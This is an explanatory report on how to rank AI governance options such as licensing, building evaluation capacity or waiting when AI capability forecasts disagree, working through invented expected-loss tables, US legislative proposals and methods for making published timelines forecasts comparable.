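# Ranking AI Governance Options When Capability Forecasts Disagree: Combining Models and Testing the Weights

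## The decision, the forecasts and a worked example

AI governance covers the laws, public bodies and company policies that steer how people build and use AI systems. Much of it concerns systems that do not exist yet, so the people who write the rules rely on forecasts, which are made in very different ways. Some forecasters extend a trend, such as the growth in computing power used to train AI systems. Some build growth models, in which investment and research effort drive progress. Others survey experts, collect the predictions of a crowd, or look up how often comparable technologies caused comparable harm in the past (a base rate). The assumptions behind these methods cannot all be true, and their dates for roughly the same milestone can differ by ten years or more.

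Clearer definitions would remove some of the disagreement. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the policy research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that forecasters often mean different things by "artificial general intelligence". They also found that people with similar training in the same organisation still disagree considerably when looking at the same data, and they warn that this may last until events settle the matter. A legislature that holds out for agreement is therefore choosing to wait, possibly until then.

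Decision-makers don't need to settle the forecast before choosing an option. They need to know which option ranks highest, and people who disagree about a probability often agree about that. Two engineers who put the chance of a flood at 30% and 70% will both raise the dyke if it is cheap enough. The task is to compare the options under several forecasts and check whether the top-ranked option depends on how much weight each forecast gets.

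A few terms need fixing. A *governance option* is an action that a government, regulator or developer could choose, and waiting counts as one. A *model* is any source of forecasts that enters the comparison as one unit, whether a set of equations or a panel of people; the word does not refer here to AI systems. The *expected loss* of an option is its cost plus the harm left under it, averaged over what may happen. For a single event that either happens or does not, and that does no harm if it does not happen, the formula is short:

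expected loss = cost of the option + probability of the event × harm left if the event happens

A *ranking* lists the options from lowest to highest expected loss, and each model produces its own. A *model weight* is a model's share of influence when an analyst combines several models; these weights sum to one. A *value weight* is the importance a decision-maker gives to one kind of outcome relative to another, such as harm avoided relative to benefits delayed. A forecaster's past accuracy can help an analyst set a model weight, but it can't show which value weight is right.

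### Three options under three models

The numbers in this example are invented. A government is deciding what to do about AI systems that could cause severe harm, and it has three estimates of the probability that such a system will appear within five years. A fast-progress model, which assumes that recent rapid gains will continue, gives 0.60. An expert panel gives 0.20, and a base-rate model, built on the record of earlier technologies, gives 0.05.

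The government has three options. It can license developers now, requiring them to get permission before releasing a powerful AI system. This costs 20, counting paperwork, delay and late or lost benefits, and leaves harm of 20 if the event happens. It can build evaluation capacity, meaning staff and tools for testing AI systems, which costs 5 and leaves harm of 60, or 85 under the fast-progress model, where AI systems overtake the evaluators. Or it can wait, which costs nothing and leaves the full harm of 100.

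Evaluation capacity under the fast-progress model therefore has an expected loss of 5 + 0.60 × 85 = 56. The same sum for every option and model gives this table (invented figures):

| | Fast-progress model | Expert panel | Base-rate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the event | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Licensing now | **32** | 24 | 21 |
| Building evaluation capacity | 56 | **17** | 8 |
| Waiting | 60 | 20 | **5** |

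A different option ranks first under each model. Licensing leads by 24 under the fast-progress model, while the top options under the panel and the base-rate model each lead by only 3.

Forecasters can back the same option without agreeing on the probability, as long as their estimates fall in the same range. If the harm left by evaluation capacity is 60, waiting ranks first when the probability is below 0.125, licensing ranks first above 0.375, and evaluation capacity ranks first in between. Two forecasters who say 0.15 and 0.35 would therefore both choose evaluation capacity, even though their estimates differ by more than a factor of two. A third who says 0.10 would choose waiting, despite nearly agreeing with the first.

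The fast-progress modellers hold a different view of what evaluation capacity does, putting the remaining harm at 85. At that value, evaluation capacity beats licensing only when the probability is below about 0.23, and beats waiting only when it is above about 0.33. No probability satisfies both conditions, so evaluation capacity never ranks first. Even if these modellers accepted the panel's forecast of 0.20, their losses would be 24 for licensing, 22 for evaluation capacity and 20 for waiting, so they would choose to wait and still disagree with the panel.

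Sarma and colleagues write that a forecast of a 20% chance is little help to a decision-maker in judging whether a given course of action would change that chance. Their figure happens to match the panel's. They want forecasters to answer conditional questions about what happens if a particular policy goes ahead. For simplicity, the worked example holds the probability fixed whatever the government does and assumes that an option changes only the harm that remains, although real licensing might also make the event less likely.

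Changing the value weights can change which option ranks first, even if the forecasts stay the same. The table counts a point of cost and a point of harm as equally bad. A decision-maker who cares twice as much about cost, perhaps because she is especially concerned about delayed medicines, would double the first term of the formula. Under the panel's forecast, the losses become 44 for licensing, 22 for evaluation capacity and 20 for waiting, so she would wait, whereas building evaluation capacity has the lowest loss in the panel's table. Because she disagrees with the panel about how much cost matters rather than about AI progress, more forecasting would not resolve the disagreement.

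Weights can also change the choice outside invented tables. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) scored sets of policies against harms from generative AI in the media, such as political manipulation. Each set's score is the harm it would mitigate plus its support among lay people minus its cost, with an adjustable weight on each term. With equal weights, the search chose a few cheap and popular measures, but with most of the weight on mitigating harm, it chose a large and varied collection. The harm figures came from a language model tuned to match lay people's ratings, so they measure how bad a story about the future looks to readers. This limits what the study can show about which policies work, but it matters less for the observation that the weights drove the choice.

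### The same options in Congress

All three options had counterparts in American politics in September 2026, though real proposals are messier than rows in a table.

Licensing is the option closest to a draft bill that senators were negotiating that month. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers take reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test their products. Negotiators were also discussing how the government might block the release of AI systems it deems unsafe. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would also override state AI laws. A true licence would go further by requiring the developer to get permission first. Under the draft, the government would have to object, and the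 company could fight the decision in federal court.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, is the bill closest to the evaluation capacity option. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), it would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security with authority to license independent organisations that assess AI companies. Developers of the most capable systems would have to publish information about those systems, write plans for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside review, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The bill would license assessors rather than AI systems, but it partly overlaps with the licensing option because it would also let the commerce secretary suspend a company's development work in the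 face of an "imminent catastrophic risk".

Congress can wait without passing a bill. President Trump said on 14 September that existing authorities give the government adequate tools, and House Speaker Mike Johnson had said the day before that Congress can't rush AI legislation. But one provision in the package from which the FRONTIER Act came would write a kind of waiting into law. It would override state laws on how developers build AI systems, for three years unless Congress renews the ban. If Congress passed this provision alone, it would stop the states from acting and put nothing in place of their rules, whereas passing it with the FRONTIER Act would replace state rules with federal ones. By mid-September neither the Senate draft nor the House package had reached a floor vote, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November.

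### Doubt about a number and doubt about the model

Suppose the fast-progress modellers are unsure of their growth rate, and other plausible rates would put the probability anywhere between 0.40 and 0.80 (these figures are also invented). At 0.40 the losses are 28 for licensing, 39 for evaluation capacity and 40 for waiting. At 0.80 they are 36, 73 and 80. Licensing has the lowest loss across the whole range, by at least 11 points, so the ranking would look robust if an analyst tested only this model, even though the panel and the base-rate model both put licensing last.

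The range from 0.40 to 0.80 expresses uncertainty about one parameter, the growth rate. Varying the growth rate shows how much the model's answer changes if its account of AI progress is right, but it can't test that account. For that, an analyst needs *structurally different forecasts*, which make different assumptions about what drives AI progress.

Biological Anchors, one of the best-known forecasting frameworks, by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, illustrates the difference between doubt about a framework's inputs and doubt about its structure. Its dates depend heavily on what the user assumes about willingness to spend, the computing power required and the pace of algorithmic progress. Sarma and colleagues call for independent checks on which of those assumptions matters most, which would clarify the uncertainty within the framework. They separately ask for competing models with different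 structural assumptions, because the field relies on a handful of frameworks centred on computing power, and their agreement might come from shared omissions.

Economists who advise central banks ran into this problem long ago. They designed interest-rate rules to hold up under uncertainty, usually by taking one reference model of the economy and guarding against modest departures from it. Levin and Williams (2003), whom *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026) quotes, warned that the robustness of such rules "may be somewhat illusory", since policymakers are far more uncertain about the model than the method allows for. Even the direction of the advice depended on how economists represented the uncertainty, so a claim to have allowed for uncertainty is not very reassuring unless it specifies which uncertainty. One tradition, which goes back to William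 Brainard, treats the size of a policy's effect as uncertain and recommends smaller moves. The other, robust control, guards against the worst model close to the reference model and tended to recommend larger moves.

Analysts call it *deep uncertainty* when the parties cannot agree on either the right model or the probabilities. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that the usual approach, predicting first and acting on the prediction, then fails in one of two ways. Either the actors cannot agree on the assumptions and nobody acts, or they act with too much confidence and the plan fails when the future turns out differently. Both could happen with the invented table. A committee split evenly among the three models could argue for years, and a committee of fast-progress modellers would choose licensing at once and consider the matter settled.

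### Fixing the options, the horizon and the measure first

Before anyone looks at a forecast, someone has to decide which options to compare, over what period, and what counts as a loss. Each of these choices can determine which option ranks first, regardless of the forecasts. The choices should be written down beforehand because people who have seen the table can tell which ones would suit them.

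The ranking depends on which options are listed. If evaluation capacity is removed from the invented table, the panel's favourite becomes waiting, with an expected loss of 20 against 24. Waiting then has the lowest expected loss under two of the three models, so the dispute looks like a fast-progress minority against everyone else, though nobody has changed a forecast. The table also omits staged rules, which would tighten as AI systems become more capable. *AI under great uncertainty* (Nordström, 2021) lists unidentified options, unidentified consequences and an unclear boundary around the problem among the features that distinguish decisions about AI in public services from ordinary decisions under risk. An expected-loss formula cannot fix any of these because it compares only the rows already in the table.

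One remedy is to ask more people. Barnett and colleagues compared policies from lay people who had read short scenarios of AI harm and suggested what various parties should do. After near-duplicates were merged, 31 actions remained for political manipulation alone, enough for over two billion combinations. The researchers then rated each action for cost and could mark it as legally or technically infeasible. It seems right to list the options before judging them, since people who do both at once tend to leave out options they already doubt.

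It is better to keep politically unlikely options in the comparison and report their prospects separately than to drop them at the outset. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) reports a policy Delphi, a survey in which experts answer in rounds, on the future of AI governance in Europe. The experts rated how probable and how desirable each statement was. They found strong global institutions highly desirable but much less probable, and they thought it rather unlikely that governments would significantly restrict the development of ever larger AI systems on safety grounds. An analyst might drop licensing on that evidence. Evaluation capacity would then rank first under the fast-progress model, with a loss of 56 against 60, and the reader would not learn that licensing has a loss of 32 under the same model.

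The horizon can do even more damage. Suppose each model's probability comes from a constant yearly chance, and keep the costs and harms as they are. Over one year the three probabilities shrink to about 0.17, 0.04 and 0.01. Over twenty years they grow to about 0.97, 0.59 and 0.19. The favourites move with them (invented figures):

| Horizon | Fast-progress model | Expert panel | Base-rate model |
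|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Waiting | Waiting | Waiting |
| 5 years | Licensing | Evaluation capacity | Waiting |
| 20 years | Licensing | Licensing | Evaluation capacity |

Waiting ranks first under all three models with a one-year horizon, because that horizon leaves out nearly all the time in which the models disagree. Someone who trusts the base-rate model has a reason to prefer short horizons, while someone who trusts the fast-progress model has a reason to prefer longer ones. The twenty-year row also makes licensing look better than it should, because the table uses a cost of 20 for both a five-year and a twenty-year regime, and the longer one would surely cost more.

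The horizon should come from the decision itself, mainly from how long an option takes to start working and how soon anyone could revisit it. Options often take longer to start working than they seem to. Sarma and colleagues note that research programmes take years to mature and that expanding unemployment insurance or retraining takes years of legislative and administrative work. One respondent in the European Delphi recalled that the EU's AI Act took several years to draft and that many still thought it rushed. The time until a decision is revisited can be written into the law, as with the three-year limit on the proposed override of state rules. For a law that needs a year or two to pass and a few more to show results, five years is a defensible horizon. One year is too short, because licensing and evaluation capacity would both incur costs before they had any effect.

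The choice also depends on how loss is measured. If loss includes only the harm left when the event happens, the invented losses for licensing fall to 12 under the fast-progress model, 4 under the panel and 1 under the base-rate model. The corresponding losses are 51, 12 and 3 for evaluation capacity, and 60, 20 and 5 for waiting. Licensing has the lowest loss under all three models. This measure always favors the option that reduces harm most, however much it costs, so the forecasts no longer affect the choice.

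Forgone benefits are much easier to leave out of an analysis than costs, because there is seldom anything to count. Sarma and colleagues list the burdens of premature or badly designed regulation, including compliance costs that favour large incumbents over start-ups and limits on the defensive uses of AI tools. They observe that nobody can count the innovations people never pursued, and that such diffuse, delayed losses carry less weight in debate than vivid harms. Even careful studies can miss forgone benefits. Barnett and colleagues define cost as the burden on whoever must carry out the action, on a scale from "manageable within existing budgets" to substantial new funding or major operational change. A ban on a useful service would get a low cost rating, because the rating would cover the government's burden of imposing the ban but not the users' loss of the service. That loss might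 appear in the participatory rating, if the lay raters thought of it.

An analyst can just as easily slant the analysis the other way. The same RAND authors say that an argument from catastrophic risk, pushed far enough, can justify almost any level of precautionary spending. So the analyst should list all the losses, including both harms and forgone benefits, and the value weight on each, before anyone knows which option the list will favour.

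### How far practice has got

Most of the parts needed for this kind of ranking already exist. Barnett and colleagues vary the value weights and examine how the preferred set of policies changes, but their comparison doesn't use capability forecasts, and their scenarios all describe harms about five years ahead. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) presents a tool for comparing AI policies on explicit criteria and showing the trade-offs between goals. It responds to a concern that policymakers have begun to score legislation with commercial language models, whose results vary with the prompt and whose value judgements are hidden.

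Researchers have also made progress in predicting what a policy will do. *GPS-Bench* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) assembles 1,233 laws and other policy instruments and tests how well language models predict whether a measure passes, which groups it affects, and whether it helps or harms them. These predictions could one day supply the harm column of a table like the one above. The benchmark includes forecasts of AI progress only as published scenarios, in one lightly weighted layer that the researchers evaluate separately.

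Other work argues for the approach but does not apply it. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) concludes that public governance cannot depend on a single forecast of progress to 2030, and acknowledges that it does not test its proposed arrangement empirically. Mengesha recommends robust decision making, which tests candidate strategies against hundreds of plausible futures, but his own proposal is a public registry where companies and agencies would file their plans for specified emergencies. Sarma and colleagues use judgement, without loss figures or weights, to separate policies worth having on any timeline, such as evaluation capacity, from those that make sense only on some. The invented table suggests that figures might help, because they require an estimate of what evaluation capacity achieves if AI systems advance faster than evaluators can keep up. Without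 that estimate, evaluation capacity looks like a safe choice on any timeline.

A full analysis would start from several structurally different forecasts, work out what each option costs and leaves under each forecast, and then test how the ranking depends on the weights given to the models. No published AI study appears to have done all of this by early October 2026. This claim is tentative because the relevant work is scattered across preprints, think-tank reports and blogs, where a study is easy to miss.

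*Powerless Predictions*, a 2025 essay by the policy writer Anton Leicht, may help explain the gap. It argues that forecasts should inform strategy and then advocacy, but that almost nobody works out what they imply for policy. One of his examples is California's vetoed bill SB 1047, whose supporters, in his view, failed to foresee how imprecise thresholds based on computing power would become. He offers cases but no systematic count, and some of the people he criticises reply that this work goes on in private. Instead of combining forecasts, he wants each advocacy organisation to bet on one specific prediction and build its alliances and proposals around it, so that some group is ready whichever future arrives. That may be sound advice for a field with dozens of organisations, where one can fail while another succeeds, but a national government gets one licensing law or none and has to answer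 to people who believe each of the forecasts.

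## Making forecasts from different models comparable

All three models in the invented example give a probability for the same event over the same five years. Published forecasts almost never share an event and a period. One gives the length of a programming task, another the year in which a company could do without its human researchers, and another the year in which most members of a panel will agree that general AI exists. An analyst first has to convert them into one unit, and the conversion can change a probability by more than the forecasters disagree.

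### What the forecasts assume and predict

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures their capability by time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that a system completes at a given success rate. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the 80% horizon reached 3 hours and 6 minutes in May 2026 with a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, up from an hour and a half in April. Extrapolation assumes that such growth continues at a steady rate. If the horizon doubled every six months, a rate chosen only for illustration, it would pass eight hours in January 2027. The institute's panel expected this to happen later, with median forecasts of 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) and 2037 among members of the public.

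A horizon in hours also does not translate directly into an event that a government cares about. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google that imply much shorter horizons on real research tasks. The OpenAI data also imply that horizons grew much more slowly between June and October. His critique uses little if any data from Anthropic, which has not released equally detailed data.

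The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, simulates AI research that speeds up as AI systems take over more of the work. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) dates milestones such as the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model did, largely because the group had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before that point. In November 2026 the group's forecasts moved sharply earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. Previously, even the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They published in a hurry and say the modelling may contain errors, though probably none that would undo the main conclusion.

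Compute models estimate how much computing power a very capable AI system would need and when a developer could afford it. In Biological Anchors, Cotra based the requirement on biology, with estimates from about 10^24 operations, at the low end for a human lifetime, to 10^52, at the high end for the whole of evolution. A review of timelines by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, gives the model's median date as 2052. The model is now mainly of historical interest, since Cotra's own forecast had moved to 2040 within two years. Epoch's Direct Approach, from May 2023, has much the same design but bases the requirement on scaling laws, the measured relation between computing power and performance.

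Base-rate models leave the engineering out. Tom Davidson's semi-informative priors, which Epoch AI rated highest among models of this kind, treat AI research as a series of trials that have all failed so far. Suppose each year is one trial, and someone at the start of the field would have given the first year a chance *p* of success. After *n* failed years, the simplest version gives this chance of success within the next *m* years:

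probability = m / (n + m + 1/p − 1)

From 1956 to 2020, the field had 64 years without success. With *p* at one half, as in Laplace's classic rule, the chance of success by 2036 is 16/81, or about 20%. With *p* at 1%, it is 16/179, or about 9%. Both calculations use the same historical record, so the difference comes entirely from *p*, a guess about what was reasonable to believe in 1956.

Surveys, panels and crowds have no explicit model, and assume only that the people asked know something useful. AI Impacts has surveyed researchers since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the latest round, which AI Impacts published in September 2026 from answers collected in December 2024. The organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses and analysed 1,580 responses. They think the sample underweights researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences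 where the survey finds its names. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) instead questions the same people repeatedly.

Metaculus, a website that aggregates its users' predictions, sets its own test for general AI. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises that test as too strict because it includes robotics, and too lax because it requires no long-running independent work. The site also seems to attract forecasters who are unusually interested in AI, which could affect its forecasts a good deal. In October 2022 the Metaculus crowd gave general AI a 63% chance by 2050, by Epoch AI's figures. That same year, 33 superforecasters gave a median of 25% by 2048 using the same definition, so wording can't explain the gap.

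The latest values look like this.

| Forecast | Target | Value | Date made |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Length of software task an AI system completes with 80% success | 3 h 6 min | May 2026 |
| AI Futures Project | A company would rather have only automated researchers than the best human team without AI | Likely in 2027, if nobody slows development | November 2026 |
| Biological Anchors | Transformative AI, roughly as consequential as the Industrial Revolution | Median 2052 | 2020 |
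| Direct Approach | Transformative AI | Median 2036 | 2023 |
| Semi-informative priors | Transformative or general AI | 20% by 2100 | 2021 |
| AI Impacts, by task | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Median 2042 | December 2024 |
| AI Impacts, by occupation | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | Median 2098 | December 2024 |
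| LEAP experts | Most panel members agree that a commercially available AI system beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | 80% before 2100; median 2050 if so | April–May 2026 |
| Metaculus | General AI by the site's own test | About five years from 2025, as Sarma and colleagues report | Early 2026 |

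Averaging the dates in this table would be meaningless, since they are dates for different things.

### From a published forecast to one event

The analyst first picks an event that would change which option is best. For the invented government, "appear" is too vague, so let the event be that a developer puts an AI system capable of severe harm into use within five years. A system that exists only in a laboratory doesn't count, because the licensing option concerns release.

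Sarma and colleagues separate three targets that forecasts often mix: technical capability, deployment, and the transformation of society. The AI Futures milestone concerns capability inside one company. LEAP's definition also requires the system to be on sale and not too expensive. A forecast of economic growth concerns the effect on society. The harm column in the invented example already includes the effect on society, so an analyst who also entered a probability of catastrophe would count that effect twice.

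Sorting the targets requires careful reading of the original questions. Sarma and colleagues describe the survey's occupation question as one about economic deployment as well as capability. But Tom Adamczewski (2024) reports in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the question included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption", so it is a capability question despite its much later forecast date.

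Here is how the three probabilities in the worked example could have come about (all figures invented).

| | Fast-progress model | Expert panel | Base-rate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 75% that the system is feasible within five years | 50% that it is feasible within five years, if it is feasible before 2100 | About 1% a year that such a technology enters use |
| Chance that the condition holds | No condition | 0.80 | No condition |
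| Chance that a developer puts it into use in time | 0.80 | 0.50 | Already included |
| Probability of the event | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

Using the panel's 50% without conversion would rank licensing first, with a loss of 30, compared with 35 for evaluation capacity and 50 for waiting. Using the converted figure of 20% ranks evaluation capacity first, even though the panel's view of AI progress is the same.

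Nobody asked the panel whether developers would put the system into use, so the analyst supplied one of the panel's multipliers, 0.50, and should say so in the table. The analyst probably can't defend 0.50 against 0.60, but varying the number shows that evaluation capacity stays first for any value between about 0.31 and 0.94.

A forecast of one capability can sometimes put a bound on the probability of another without any multiplier. A system that can do every task better than people can presumably also do the harmful ones, and a much narrower system might do them too. The probability that machines can do every task better than people by some date is then a lower limit on the probability that a dangerous capability exists by that date. Often the forecast supports nothing more precise than such a bound.

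### Removing conditions and filling in years

The LEAP median of 2050 is easy to misquote. Panel members first gave the chance that most of them would agree before 2100 that general AI exists, and the median expert said 80%. They then gave dates on the supposition that this happens: 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Without the supposition, each probability shrinks by a fifth, so the chance by 2050 is 0.80 × 0.50, or 40%. (The product of two medians need not equal the median of each person's own product, so an analyst with the individual answers should multiply those.)

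The general rule for removing a condition is:

P(event) = P(condition) × P(event if it holds) + P(no condition) × P(event if it fails)

For LEAP, the last term is zero because if agreement doesn't come before 2100, it can't come by 2050. The AI Futures forecast is harder to convert because it assumes no deliberate slowdown. A milestone could still arrive in 2027 despite a slowdown, so the last term needs an estimate that the headline forecast doesn't provide. A licensing law might itself be the slowdown, so the conversion partly depends on forecasts conditional on policy.

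Old forecasts also need to be conditioned on the event not having happened yet. Epoch AI's summary of Metaculus in October 2022 listed a 10% chance of general AI by 2025 and a 29% chance by 2030. Since it had not arrived by 2025, the implied chance for the following five years is (0.29 − 0.10) / 0.90, or about 21%. This adjustment accounts only for the years that have passed, not for anything the forecasters have learned since 2022.

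A government with a five-year horizon needs a probability for 2031, and LEAP's earliest quantile is 2039. The usual remedy is to fit a smooth curve through the published points. AI Impacts and Epoch AI have both used the gamma distribution, which allows only positive waiting times and has a long right tail. Its density at *t* years is:

f(t) = t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ) / (Γ(k) × θ^k)

The shape *k* and the scale *θ* are the two numbers to find, and Γ is the gamma function, which makes the total probability equal one. Counting from 2026, LEAP's three dates are 13, 24 and 39 years away. The ratio of 39 to 13 fixes the shape at about 1.8, and a scale of 16 years then puts the three quantiles at 13.1, 23.7 and 39.0 years. That is close enough for dates that the experts gave in whole years. The curve supplies the figures the panel did not give:

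| Year | If agreement comes before 2100 | Without that condition | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 6% | 5% | Curve, outside the panel's range |
| 2039 | 25% | 20% | Panel |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% | Panel |
| 2056 | 62.5% | 50% | Curve, between the panel's points |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% | Panel |

So the panel's unconditional median is about 2056, six years later than the headline median. That date falls between two of the panel's own answers, so it can't be far wrong. The figure for 2031 is much less reliable. Once the condition is removed, a lognormal curve through the same outer quantiles gives 2.6% and a Weibull curve gives 5.7%. The Weibull matches the panel's median almost exactly, while the lognormal misses it by a year and a half, which is some reason to prefer the higher figure. The gamma curve also puts about 4% of its probability after 2100, which the condition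 rules out, but truncating the curve there and rescaling barely changes the result for 2031.

If this were the invented government's event, the doubt about the curve would not affect the choice, because all three figures are well below 0.125, the probability below which waiting has the lowest loss. If only some of the figures were below 0.125, the choice would depend on which one was used.

The last column of the table should stay with the numbers. Epoch AI prints interpolated values in italics and warns that the method will miss some of what forecasters believe. For example, Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist and writer on AI risk, had given "more than a 10% chance" of transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Epoch fitted a curve to only the two later estimates, and that curve gives a 24% chance before 2030. A reader who saw the 24% in a table would reasonably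 assume that Karnofsky had said it.

Adamczewski found worse fits among individual survey answers. A gamma curve can pass through two points exactly but seldom through three, and the standard method of minimising squared errors sometimes missed one of them badly. One respondent gave a 90% chance of an event within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Squared error penalises a miss of five percentage points equally at 50% and at 99%, although the miss at 99% is a far larger change of belief. Adamczewski recommends log loss, which penalises errors near 0 and 1 more heavily. His better methods hardly changed the average over the whole survey, so the choice of method matters mainly to someone who uses a single forecaster or, like the invented government, the early tail.

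### How much survey wording matters

The two AI Impacts questions both ask when unaided machines could outdo people on quality and cost. The question about "high-level machine intelligence" covers every task, and the one about "full automation of labour" covers every occupation. Occupations are made up of tasks, so respondents should expect both at about the same time. In the 2023 survey, however, the medians were 2047 and 2116, 69 years apart. In the latest round they are 2042 and 2098, still 56 years apart, and Portfolio reports that the survey's authors are unsure why.

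The context of the questions may partly explain the difference. Adamczewski notes that only the task question follows an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents forecast several particular ones, such as surgeon and shop assistant, which may remind them how much is left to automate.

Forecasts also depend on whether people are asked for a year or a probability. In 2023 AI Impacts asked half the respondents for the year by which a milestone would reach a stated probability, and half for the probability by a stated year. For machines that can do every task, respondents asked for a year gave a median of 20 years to reach 50%. Those asked for a probability gave only 30% at 20 years, and reached 50% at 40 years. Over the five years of the worked example the absolute differences are smaller, but so are the probabilities,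 and a shift from 5% to 10% can move a forecast most of the way to a switching point.

Adamczewski pools the tasks and occupations into one curve, which reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103. He reasons that readers will remember only one number anyway, and that giving them separate ones lets them pick. Of 20 articles citing the 2023 survey, six gave only the earlier, task-based date, one gave both dates, and none gave only the later one. His worry is sound, but the pooled curve hides whether the wording changes which option is chosen. It is safer to run the comparison once with each wording. If the same option wins both times, the unexplained 56 years do not affect the choice.

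### One group's inputs in another group's model

When a panel's forecasts of spending and technical progress are fed into a published model, the result should not be presented as the panel's own view of AI. A post that Rose Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute shows why. The institute had run a forecasting tournament in 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Some of its questions matched inputs of Epoch's Direct Approach, so the post replaced Epoch's values for those inputs with the tournament's and kept most of Epoch's other values.

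The forecasts differed most on how fast spending on the biggest training runs would grow. Epoch's range was 34% to 91% a year, the superforecasters' was 6% to 11%, and the experts' was 6% to 20%. The model's median date moved from 2036 to 2065 with the superforecasters' inputs and to 2052 with the experts'. But when the institute asked the same groups directly, their answers were far more sceptical than the results the model produced from their inputs.

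| Transformative AI by 2070 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Direct Approach with the group's inputs | 53% | 65% |
| The group's direct answer | 3.75% | 16% |

In odds, the superforecasters' two figures differ by a factor of about 29 and the experts' by a factor of about 10.

Different definitions probably explain some of this. The direct question counted AI as transformative only if world output in some year exceeded its previous peak by more than 15%, whereas the model works from the computing power needed to build such a system. A forecaster could expect the system to exist by 2070 but think regulation, slow adoption or physical bottlenecks will keep growth below 15%. The inputs also matched only loosely, because the tournament asked about efficiency on one image-recognition task, while the model requires an estimate of progress in AI algorithms generally. But it seems likely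 that many participants didn't accept that enough computing power produces transformative AI on the model's schedule. They could answer the questions about inputs sincerely and still doubt this.

The direct answers are also unstable when the probabilities are this small. During the tournament, the median superforecaster gave 2.75% for the same growth threshold by 2100. That is lower than the 3.75% by 2070 in the later survey, even though allowing thirty more years cannot make the event less likely.

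When comparing options, the 53% should be attributed to a variant of the Direct Approach with pessimistic inputs, and the 3.75% to the superforecasters. An analyst who enters 53% as the superforecasters' forecast counts the compute model twice and leaves out the panel's forecast. This error could change which option ranks first. In the invented table, if evaluation capacity leaves harm of 60, licensing ranks first at a probability of 0.53 and waiting ranks first at 0.04.

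### Finding forecasts with shared ancestry

Sarma and colleagues observe that surveys, prediction markets and compute models have all moved towards earlier dates, and argue that this consistency across independent methods strengthens the signal. How much it strengthens the signal depends on how independent the methods are, and several of them derive from the same sources.

The simplest way to check whether forecasts share sources is to list each one's data, published models and authors, and look for overlaps. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say their original AI Futures model used METR's time horizons to set the computing power needed for automated coding. They call this a serious weakness because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to automated coding, and they have since added two other anchors, company revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers.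 Treating the METR trend and the original AI Futures model as two separate models therefore counts the same measurements twice. Naam makes the same complaint about several well-known charts. *Timelines to Transformative AI*, a survey of such forecasts, found most recent medians within 10 to 40 years, but urges caution about their similarity because many of them rest on common assumptions about scaling.

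Forecasters' written reasons are the best evidence that a crowd has read the models its forecast is being combined with. In Hadshar's account of the 2022 tournament, one team explained that its higher estimates of spending "follow Cotra in predicting pretty fast scaling". Some of the tournament inputs to the Direct Approach therefore came from people who had Cotra's Biological Anchors in mind, and the Direct Approach already resembles Biological Anchors. Epoch AI's review lists Karnofsky's forecast as a separate entry, although he drew on several of the models it covers. Epoch avoids some of this double counting by averaging explicit models and human judgements separately, since people may already have used the models in forming their views.

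When forecasters don't give reasons for a revision, its date can help show what prompted it. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that perhaps 80% of the speed-up came from AI. Lifland and colleagues based their move to 2027 on this estimate. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi lists several others who reconsidered their timelines after the same report, including the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Several forecasts that move within days of one another reflect a single piece of news. METR's estimate may be right, but METR itself allowed for anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and if the estimate is wrong, the revisions based on it will all be wrong too.

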